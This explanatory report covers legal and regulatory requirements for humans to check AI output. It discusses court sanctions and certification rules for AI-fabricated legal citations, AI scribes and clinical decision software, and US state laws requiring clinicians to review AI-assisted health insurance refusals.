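The main rule in US federal trial courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to have it after further investigation. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves, and a judge can penalize anyone who breaks it.

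Rule 11 doesn't mention AI, but judges have readily applied it to AI-written filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, the judge punished them less for the original brief than for their response when the court asked for the missing opinions. They submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written.

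US lawyers must also follow their state's rules of professional conduct, most of which are based on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). In Formal Opinion 512, published on 29 July 2024, the ABA explained how the model applies to generative AI. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, candor toward courts and supervision among the opinion's main themes. A competent lawyer understands a tool's limits well enough to know what needs checking. Candor includes correcting a false statement already made to a court. Supervision means a partner is responsible for having sensible procedures in place when a junior colleague or an assistant uses AI. The opinion is advisory, so discipline is still up to each state.

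Under Opinion 512, the required verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by the legal data company Vaquill, 2026). In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate, they need not necessarily read every contract. A sample may therefore be enough for some internal work, but it would not be enough for a brief, where one invented case can mislead the court.

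### Courts that require a certificate

In 2023, individual federal judges began ordering lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text in their filings. Court systems have since considered similar rules, but disagree about whether the rules add anything.

The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, is the first federal appeals court to adopt one. As Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) explains, anyone who signs a filing there from 1 January 2027 will certify that a human independently verified that:

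- the cited authorities exist;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- each authority supports the point for which the filing cites it;
- the document complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

The 10th Circuit can strike out a filing that breaks its human fact-check rule, treat the affected argument as abandoned, or decide the whole appeal against the party. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) lists fines and payment of some of the opponent's legal fees as further penalties.

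The rule covers all filings, however the lawyer prepared them. Henderson describes it as covering filings that use AI, which was true of the draft published in September 2026, but the court extended it after public comments. National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* had asked whether a lawyer who used AI only to correct grammar would have to certify anything. That question no longer matters, and a judge faced with a fake case doesn't need to find out which software produced it.

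The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate in November 2023 and rejected it in June 2024. It said that existing duties were sufficient and that "I used AI" would be no excuse. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reports that the court's notice cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals by mistake, because of a missing digit. The court has since corrected it. Even without a certificate requirement, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026 for unverified AI-generated briefing and for being evasive about it.

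*Fletcher* supports the Fifth Circuit's view that courts can already punish unchecked work. The case for a certificate is that it tells people what to do before they file. "Reasonable inquiry" is vague, and someone unfamiliar with AI might think that asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer is enough. An instruction to verify independently that each authority exists makes that mistake less likely. The National Law Review's commentator supports the Tenth Circuit's rule but concedes that nobody has shown that it improves compliance. The commentator also points out that when a court treats an argument as abandoned, the client may lose a good point because the lawyer was careless.

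Other courts have made their own choices:

- Florida's Supreme Court issued a new rule that Rabb (2026) reported in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*. Filers must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", in the words quoted by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).
- Connecticut's judges require independent verification of citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and they can end a case over a violation, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.
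- In Ontario, since 1 September 2026, lawyers must sign a statement that every authority in their written argument is genuine and stands for the point made. Mondaq's *Ontario’s New AI Rules* notes that expert witnesses must give a similar assurance about the documents they relied on.
- The Supreme Court of Texas has given preliminary approval to a rule under which a signature vouches that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. It expected the rule to start on 1 October 2026 but had not issued a final order by 1 December.
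- Pennsylvania took comments until 24 November on a certificate for AI-generated content, as Times Leader's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* reports.
- Illinois courts expect thorough review under existing duties and advise against making lawyers disclose their use of AI.

The scope of these rules matters because invented cases make up only about half of the errors found in filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis by the legal website LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in US filings. Of these, 53 percent were cases that do not exist, 26 percent were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20 percent were false quotations. A lawyer could satisfy the Texas wording and still cite a real case that doesn't support the argument. The Tenth Circuit and Ontario require someone to check for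 that too.

### *Ayinde v Haringey*

The leading English decision began as a housing dispute. The London borough of Haringey had decided that Frederick Ayinde was not in priority need of housing. Mr Ayinde asked for a review and sued because the council did not house him in the meantime. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, took the case and instructed a pupil (trainee) barrister to draft the grounds of claim.

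The grounds cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The grounds also stated that the Housing Act required the council to provide accommodation during a review, although the relevant section only permits this, using the word "may".

The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that the cases could not be found. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times but never received them. In March it sent the council a reply, drafted by the barrister, that called the mistakes cosmetic and refused to explain them. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs, which are expenses caused by lawyers' own misconduct. He found that the barrister had included the cases without caring whether they existed, but he could not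 determine whether AI had produced them.

Two senior judges then considered the matter together with a second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for £89.4 million. A solicitor in that case had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools among other sources. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One was a fictitious decision attributed to the judge hearing the application.

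English lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court, according to the High Court's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (6 June 2025). These sources include the National Archives' database of judgments, the government's database of legislation and the official law reports. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

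An earlier tribunal had advised people to ask the AI tool not to answer if it was unsure and to describe weaknesses in the case it was making. The High Court did not think this materially reduced the risk. It considered the critical safeguard to be comparing the output with an authoritative source.

The barrister denied using AI for research, though she later accepted that she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realizing what they were. The court found that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because of her inexperience, questions about how her chambers had trained and supervised her, and the difficulty of resolving disputed facts in a summary hearing. It said this decision was not a precedent.

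The court referred the barrister to the Bar Standards Board, and referred the law centre's solicitor and Mr Al-Haroun's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The law centre's solicitor had not known that the cases were fake, but he responded inadequately to the council's clear warning. A paralegal who had passed on every message and followed instructions was not at fault. Guidance had been available since 2023, and the judges concluded that more guidance would not be enough. They expect heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and will ask about those measures in future cases.

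The outcome of *Ayinde* did not depend on whether AI wrote the false citations, because a lawyer must check that a case exists before citing it. Nobody established that AI wrote them, although *Ayinde* is usually described as a case about AI.

Disciplinary bodies have since imposed heavier penalties. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) struck a lawyer off the register of foreign lawyers in its first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. The lawyer admitted using AI tools and making errors as a result, and nobody alleged dishonesty. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that the fake material was part of the lawyer's defense in a disciplinary case before the same tribunal. The tribunal found that typographical mistakes in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct.

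### How many cases, and what penalties

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started the AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also thinks the total is small relative to the number of cases courts handle.

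The decline is recent and starts from a high level. Legal Reader counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The figures for the latest months may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database records only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so it can't show how many false citations went unnoticed or what share of AI-assisted filings contain false citations.

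Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 1,492 US cases, of which 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number of cases involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. In the UK, a separate list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 entries in October. Lee provisionally attributes 64 percent of them to people without a lawyer and 18 percent to lawyers, and cautions that some entries are only suspected uses of AI (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

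Not every case in Charlotin's database ended in punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, about one in five. Some judges only issued a warning. Where the database gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported.

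Courts can also bar lawyers from practicing before them. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. A federal judge in Mississippi barred two lawyers from the district's court for two years, in a case where both sides had cited fake authorities. People without a lawyer can have their cases dismissed. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit rejected a woman's employment appeal on its merits and said it would otherwise have dismissed the appeal because of her misuse of AI.

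Part of this variation reflects how candid the lawyers were. The judges in *Fletcher* and in the Ninth Circuit case both wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. A firm that finds a false citation after filing therefore has a strong reason to tell the court before anyone else does. Some of the AI exclusions described earlier could also leave the firm to pay for a client's loss itself.

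### Garfield.Law, a firm built around AI

Unlike the lawyers in the cases above, who used AI to help with their work, Garfield.Law has software do most of the work under lawyers' supervision. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court in England and Wales, from the first demand up to trial. When the SRA announced its approval, it called Garfield.Law the first purely AI-based firm it had authorized. The law firm Dechert dates the announcement to 6 May 2025.

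The SRA examined how Garfield.Law would check the quality of its output, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. It also reported that the software cannot propose case law, because language models are known to invent cases, and that it takes each step only after the client approves it. The firm monitors claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. Like every regulated law firm, Garfield.Law must also carry a minimum level of insurance to protect its clients.

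Client approval makes this a human-in-the-loop arrangement, but it is a weak check on legal quality. A plumber chasing a £2,000 invoice knows whether the customer paid and can correct the amount, but probably can't tell whether the claim relies on the right contract term. Catching that kind of error depends on the firm's own lawyers, and the SRA has not said that a solicitor reads every document before it goes out. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reported a team of around 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister. A team that size could read everything while the firm had few customers, but would have to rely on samples or automated checks if it had thousands.

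The clients can still sue somebody who is insured. For small debts, where the alternative is often no lawyer, this protection may reasonably make up for less individual attention.

### A clinician's signature on an AI-drafted note

A clinician who signs a note takes responsibility for its contents, and using an AI scribe doesn't transfer that responsibility to the vendor. A court deciding a malpractice claim will ask whether a reasonably careful clinician would have relied on the note.

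Some US states have made the duty explicit. Texas Senate Bill 1188, a 2025 law, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all records created with it under the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Unlike the court rules on citations, the law does not break the review into separate checks.

A careful review would look for at least two kinds of error. The scribe may add something that nobody said, such as a normal heart examination that never took place. It may also leave something out, such as the patient's mention of a penicillin allergy. Omissions are harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to question, so the clinician has to remember the consultation, which may be difficult after seeing 20 patients that day. If the clinic has kept the recording, someone can replay it, but otherwise the note may be the only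 detailed account of what happened.

### Software whose reasoning a clinician can review

US law also uses human review to decide which medical software needs regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
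2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

A program that recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia may meet the fourth condition if it shows the doctor the guideline it applied, the test results it used and any information missing from the record. If it shows only the name of the drug and a confidence score, the doctor has nothing to review, and the program is likely to be a device. A program that detects strokes on brain scans fails the first condition, even if its results are well explained.

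The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the data the software needs, how the algorithm works and how well it performed in testing, all in language the clinician can understand. The agency doesn't consider the condition met when a decision is so urgent that the clinician has no time for review. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

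This exemption depends on what the software allows a clinician to do. The developer doesn't have to show that any doctor opens the explanation, so a hospital where everyone accepts the recommendation within seconds can use the same unregulated product as one where doctors study the explanation. A language model can also write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A link to the guideline is more useful than the model's explanation because the doctor can read the guideline independently.

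### California's disclaimer and Illinois's limits on AI therapy

California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, applies when health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to produce messages containing a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that generative AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters.

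Review is therefore a condition for an exemption, as in the EU's labeling rule for AI-generated text. A clinic that sends 500 test-result messages a day can either attach the disclaimer to all of them or have a nurse or doctor read each one. Having them read costs more but spares patients a notice they may find off-putting, though patients may then never learn that AI wrote the message. California's AB 3030 doesn't specify how thorough the reading must be, so a nurse who skims a message in five seconds could plausibly claim to have reviewed it. The European Commission, by contrast, has ruled out quick approval for its own exemption.

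Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks and for support such as preparing notes, as long as they remain fully responsible for the output. If a therapist records or transcribes sessions for such support, the client must consent in writing. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it.

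For other tasks, human review does not make the use of AI legal. The Act forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. A therapist who read every transcript of a chatbot's sessions the same evening would still break the law. Violations can bring fines of up to $10,000 each. This ban makes sense if the main danger is the conversation itself, because a client in crisis may act on a bad reply before the therapist reads it. Utah is trying the opposite approach for prescription renewals, letting software act first within set limits.

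### What counts as checked

Much of the checking in law is tracing statements to their sources. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a judgment exists. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look, which is how Haringey's solicitor discovered the five missing cases. Software can do part of this work, and the Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records.

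The later steps need more judgment. A lawyer must read a case to decide whether it supports an argument, and two competent lawyers may disagree. Hicks lists arguments that subtly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes, and these can appear in a brief with flawless citations. A lawyer must also consider what the AI left out. The SRA's rules, for example, require solicitors to tell the court about relevant cases they know of that could affect the outcome, including unhelpful ones.

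Checking AI-written medical advice against a source is rarely enough. Suppose a patient with a sore knee writes to a clinic, and the AI drafts a reply suggesting ibuprofen. The advice agrees with ordinary guidance on joint pain, so a reviewer who checked it only against a guideline would approve it. But ibuprofen could seriously harm the patient if they have kidney disease or take a blood thinner. The reviewer needs to compare the draft with the patient's history, and may need to call the patient if the record is out of date.

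Medical errors are also less likely to come to light than legal ones. No opposing party searches a clinic's notes for mistakes, and most patients lack the training to recognize one. An invented examination can stay in a record for years until another doctor relies on it. The clinician's own review therefore matters more than the lawyer's, even though the rules describe it in less detail.

### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

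Some object that a professional who must verify everything might as well have written the document themselves. Checking can indeed use up most of the time that AI saves. Suppose AI saves a lawyer four hours on a brief that cites 20 authorities. If reading the relevant part of each takes ten minutes, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves a saving of 40 minutes.

This comparison slightly overstates the time that checking adds, because a lawyer who found those 20 cases through ordinary research would have read them along the way. Some of the checking is reading that the lawyer has postponed, and a lawyer who saves the full four hours has skipped it. AI tools are not yet reliable enough to justify skipping it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in specialist legal research tools that retrieve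 real documents before answering, though newer versions may do better. Under ABA Opinion 512, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft but not for time that the tool saved them.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) measured the effect more directly, among doctors at UC San Diego Health who received AI drafts of replies to patients. The doctors' reading time rose by about 22 percent, their replies became about 18 percent longer, and they spent no less time replying. For this task, at least with the models of that period, the objection was correct about time, although some doctors still found the drafts helpful.

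Results for AI scribes are somewhat better. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent in each note by 9.5 percent compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. Time spent in the note includes editing there, so the first scribe seems to have saved time even after some review. But the measurement can't distinguish efficient checking from hardly any checking.

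AI is likely to save the most time where checking the work is much quicker than producing it. A doctor who has just seen a patient can review a one-page summary of the consultation faster than they could type it. A lawyer gains less from a list of unfamiliar cases, because someone still has to read each one. Garfield.Law avoided that reading by not letting its software propose case law.

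## When must a clinician review an AI-assisted refusal of health cover?

In the United States, federal rules require a clinician to review refusals of cover in Medicare Advantage, and a growing number of states require the same in the plans they regulate. Nearly all of these rules apply only when the insurer considers the care medically unnecessary. Many employees are in plans that neither set of rules applies to. The reviewing clinician works for the company that would have to pay for the care, and usually knows the patient only from a file.

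### Where AI enters the decision

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes three points at which insurers decide whether to pay for care. Prior authorization happens before treatment. Concurrent review happens during treatment, as when UnitedHealth stopped paying for Mr Lokken's rehabilitation. Claims review happens after treatment, when the insurer decides whether and how much to pay. When medical necessity is at issue, insurers and regulators often call the process *utilization review*, and they call a refusal an *adverse determination*.

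Software can take the diagnosis and earlier treatments from a patient's record, compare them with the insurer's criteria, recommend a decision and draft the letter. Doctors' offices use similar tools to prepare requests and appeals.

The 84 percent figure for insurers' use of AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' 2024 survey, which covered 16 states and counted machine learning as well as AI. Not all of those insurers used AI to decide requests. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, 37 percent used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims.

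The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 68 percent of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 12 percent to deny them. A company whose software recommends refusals to a doctor might not count itself among the 12 percent.

### The Medicare Advantage rule and the WISeR pilot

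Federal regulations issued in 2023 and effective from January 2024 let Medicare Advantage insurers use AI in coverage decisions, with two limits. First, a decision on medical necessity must be "based on the circumstances of each specific individual", as quoted by the Kansas Legislative Research Department. According to KFF, the regulations and further guidance in 2024 make clear that an insurer can't decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. Second, a physician or another health professional with expertise appropriate to the service must review any refusal based on medical necessity.

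An insurer may therefore still consult a prediction of how long a patient will need rehabilitation, but it can't stop covering the stay merely because similar patients went home after 17 days. The rule took effect after Mr Lokken's cover ended in 2022.

Mello and colleagues point out that the rules don't require insurers to have a process for making sure they meet these standards. The health department proposed further safeguards against bias in November 2024, but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

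In January 2026, traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in which technology companies use AI to handle prior authorization for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. AI may flag a request, but a qualified clinician must agree before the company issues a negative decision, according to NAIRO (2026), the trade association of organizations that review disputed refusals. KFF reports that attempts to obtain information about the tools have ended in litigation, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the clinicians disagree with the software.

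### What the state laws require

RISE Health, a company that runs conferences for health insurers, counts seven states that passed laws on the subject in 2026 (*AI health insurance laws*, 2026). Legislators have used two main rules. One bans AI as the sole basis for a refusal but doesn't necessarily specify who else must take part. The other allows only a clinician to make the decision. Several states combine the two.

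| Law | In force | Limit on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | AI cannot be the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care, and a competent licensed clinician makes the final determination. |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Passed in 2025 | A health care provider independently reviews the request first, and no other source can be the sole basis for refusing it. |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may refuse, and AI cannot be the sole means. |
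| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 (AI); January 1, 2027 (reviewers) | AI cannot be the sole basis. From 2027, a physician or other professional in a similar specialty decides. |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | A competent licensed professional always makes the decision. |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | January 1, 2027 | No refusal may rest solely on AI output without a clinician's review and approval. |
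| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | AI cannot issue a refusal until a person conducts a review in which a clinical peer participates. |
| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | An individual decides, without relying solely on any other source. |
| Illinois SB 3114 | Policies from January 1, 2028 | The law restricts automated cuts in payment, not refusals of care. |

Iowa's example shows that a ban on using AI as the sole basis for a refusal may achieve little alone. The AI clause in the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) doesn't specify what else must contribute to the decision, or how much. If software recommends refusing a scan and a clerk with no medical training clicks "confirm", the insurer could argue that AI was not the only basis because the clerk agreed.

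A separate part of the same act closes most of that gap. If a physician made the request, a physician in the same or a similar specialty must decide on any refusal and sign a statement of the reasons. If the requesting physician wants to speak with the reviewer, the insurer must arrange a conversation within seven business days. A different reviewer must handle any appeal. But this part covers only requests made on or after January 1, 2027. RISE Health gives July 1, 2026 as the effective date for the whole law, which would lead an Iowan whose insurer refused a request this autumn to think these rules already applied.

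The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) combines the two formulas in one sentence, forbidding a refusal based "solely on the output" of AI without a clinician's review and approval. An insurer might claim that a refusal based on AI output and a clerk's check is not "solely" AI and so needs no clinician. That reading is hard to defend because the act's opening declaration calls for qualified human review of adverse decisions.

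Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows only a licensed physician or health professional to refuse a request as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The refusal letter must include the credentials and specialty of the provider who oversaw the decision. The act doesn't set a minimum time for the review or prevent the reviewer from reading the AI's recommendation first.

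The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) is just as firm about who decides, requiring that a competent licensed professional "always" make the refusal. But a later clause weakens this considerably by treating an insurer as compliant if its representative attests to compliance, relying reasonably on internal policies and outside vendors. The state can fine an insurer up to $5,000, but only for violations frequent enough to suggest a general business practice. In such cases it can also suspend or revoke the insurer's license, a much more serious penalty but one that a regulator will rarely want to impose.

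Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) requires a clinical peer only to participate in the review of a refusal. AI may not override the peer's judgment, but the bill doesn't specify whether a non-clinical employee may. RISE Health overstates the requirement when it describes the law as requiring a licensed provider to approve each refusal. The bill's sponsor, Kay Kirkpatrick, a retired orthopedic surgeon, told the Atlanta television station WSB-TV that a human should review the information before an insurer turns down treatment a doctor ordered.

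The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the person who refuses a request to use independent medical judgment or consult a specialist in the patient's condition. The section doesn't require that person to hold a license. When a physician brings an appeal about medical necessity, another physician must hear it, or a pharmacist may if the appeal concerns a drug.

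Utah and Arizona forbid sole reliance on any other source, which avoids the problem of defining AI. Alabama defines AI as technology that can improve through experience, so an insurer could argue that a fixed rule, such as "refuse a scan unless the patient has had six weeks of physical therapy", is not AI. A law that reserves refusals to clinicians applies whatever software the insurer uses, much as the Tenth Circuit's certificate covers every filing however the lawyer prepared it.

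Insurers also refuse requests for reasons other than medical necessity, for instance because the plan excludes a treatment. KFF notes that the state laws do not necessarily cover these administrative decisions. If a plan excludes cosmetic surgery, software may therefore be able to classify an operation as cosmetic and reject the request on its own, even though that classification can depend on a medical judgment.

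The Illinois General Assembly's new *Public Act 104-0568* deals with *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. It bars automated tools that bypass the information the billing professional submitted. Insurers must also give the physician a clinical explanation and a way to dispute the change, according to Illinois House Democrats' *Chung's Transparency in Downcoding Act Becomes Law* (2026). The patient has already been treated by then, so the doctor bears the immediate loss. For refusals of care, an older Illinois law reserves medical necessity decisions for a "clinical peer".

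### The Florida bill that described the review

Florida came close to regulating how reviewers work. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required anyone refusing a claim processed with the help of AI to analyze the facts and the policy independently of the AI, check the accuracy of its output, and then decide that the claim was not payable. Insurers would have had to record the reviewer's name, the time of the decision and the basis for it, including whatever the AI contributed.

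The bill was weaker on qualifications because it did not require the reviewer to be a clinician. It defined a "qualified human professional" as anyone with authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim. This definition made sense for a bill covering many kinds of insurance, but a claims adjuster could have followed every step and still misjudged whether a patient needed surgery.

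The Florida House passed HB 527 by 108 votes to none on March 5, 2026. The bill died in the Senate's Rules Committee on March 13 (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026), and a related Senate bill died in committee the same day.

### Why AI may approve but not refuse

Washington expressly lets algorithms approve requests without human review. Colorado permits AI-assisted "expedited approvals", and Iowa lets AI conduct the initial review and restricts only what happens after an unfavorable result. California may require clinicians to decide approvals as well as refusals, since the Kansas Legislative Research Department summarizes California's law as reserving final determinations of medical necessity to clinicians.

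The practical reason for the difference is that insurers approve most requests. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93 percent between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. If clinicians spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 requests, they would need about 167 hours. If software approved 800 of those requests, clinicians could spend half an hour on each of the other 200 and need only 100 hours. Patients with straightforward requests would also get an answer sooner.

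If an insurer wrongly refuses surgery, the patient may go without it, whereas the cost of a wrong approval falls first on the insurer. Washington reinforces this by making approvals binding. An insurer there can't withdraw an approval because it has changed its mind about medical necessity, so it has to pay for treatment its software approved by mistake. The exceptions are when someone misrepresented important facts or the patient's cover was lawfully canceled.

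Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, also argued that only physicians should have the power to deny care, because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The law also lets other licensed health professionals deny care.

Approving a request can harm the patient, because an unnecessary operation can cause complications. Other customers also eventually pay for the operation through their premiums. The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites a study in which a federal advisory commission on Medicaid notes that some research has found prior authorization to reduce costs without harming quality. Automatic approval also gives doctors' offices a reason to learn which phrases the insurer's software accepts, and many of these offices now use AI to write their requests.

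A less obvious drawback is that software may make clinicians more inclined to refuse the requests it doesn't approve, even if it never recommends refusal. Once the software has approved the easy requests, sending a clinician the rest implies that something is wrong with them. Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to examine most closely the tools that could falsely signal that a request isn't approvable.

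Requiring review of refusals but not approvals is easier to defend for an MRI scan than for spinal surgery, which can do lasting damage if the patient didn't need it. Insurers could check a sample of automatic approvals for the riskiest procedures without delaying the rest. Washington, Alabama and Colorado already require periodic review of how insurers' AI performs, and that duty isn't limited to refusals.

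### One request for surgery under three plans

Suppose a 66-year-old in Seattle who still works needs surgery for a torn shoulder tendon. The insurer's software finds no record of physical therapy and recommends refusing cover. The surgeon explained in a letter that the tear is too severe for therapy to help. How the insurer handles that letter depends on the plan.

If Washington State regulates the patient's insurance plan, a licensed professional must consider the surgeon's recommendation before refusing cover. The insurer has three calendar days, excluding holidays, to answer a complete electronic request, or one day if it is urgent. If the insurer refuses and then rejects the patient's complaint, the patient can go to an independent review organization, whose decision the insurer must carry out. The state's insurance commissioner can audit the insurer's policies for using AI.

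Federal rules apply instead if the patient has a Medicare Advantage plan. A professional with relevant expertise must still review the refusal, and the insurer must consider the patient's own circumstances, which should include the reason for skipping therapy. The patient appeals through Medicare's process. Washington State's deadlines and its rule about disclosing the reviewer's credentials generally do not apply.

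Patients have the least protection in self-insured plans, where the employer pays for care from its own funds and typically hires an insurance company to process requests. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) exempts private employers' self-insured plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects it to override state rules on AI in claims review too. An insurance company could therefore process these plans' requests with the same software it uses for plans it insures itself, but without having to meet Washington State's requirement that a licensed professional make the refusal.

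ERISA entitles the patient to a "full and fair" review, but the US Department of Labor has not explained what that means when AI is involved. If the patient appeals a refusal based on medical judgment, federal regulations require the plan to consult a health professional, and the patient can later seek an outside review. These protections apply only after a patient appeals, and few do. Employers must also act in their employees' interests when they choose and monitor the company that processes requests, but KFF reports that employees who have sued over their health plans have so far failed to enforce that duty.

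This gap is large because most workers with employer insurance are in self-insured plans. Some low-income patients also fall outside the new state rules. Washington's law does not yet cover Medicaid managed care, although the legislature said it intends to extend the protections as soon as feasible. Federal Medicaid rules don't mention AI, but they do require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make the decision to refuse cover.

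### Does the clinician's review change anything?

Insurers argue that AI makes decisions faster and frees clinicians for difficult cases. Software can also apply the same criteria to every file, while two tired doctors may apply them differently. Critics accept part of this argument. Stanford Health Policy, reporting on an article by Mello and colleagues in *Health Affairs* in January 2026, notes that human reviewers and older algorithms both make frequent errors.

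In June 2025, insurers that together cover nearly eight in ten Americans also pledged that medical professionals would review all refusals made on clinical grounds. NAIRO, whose members are paid to do human reviews, calls the pledge part of a "federal floor", which overstates it because the pledge is voluntary. For the Seattle patient in a self-insured plan, the pledge may be the only reason a clinician sees the file before the first refusal, if the company processing the request signed it and applies it to employers' plans.

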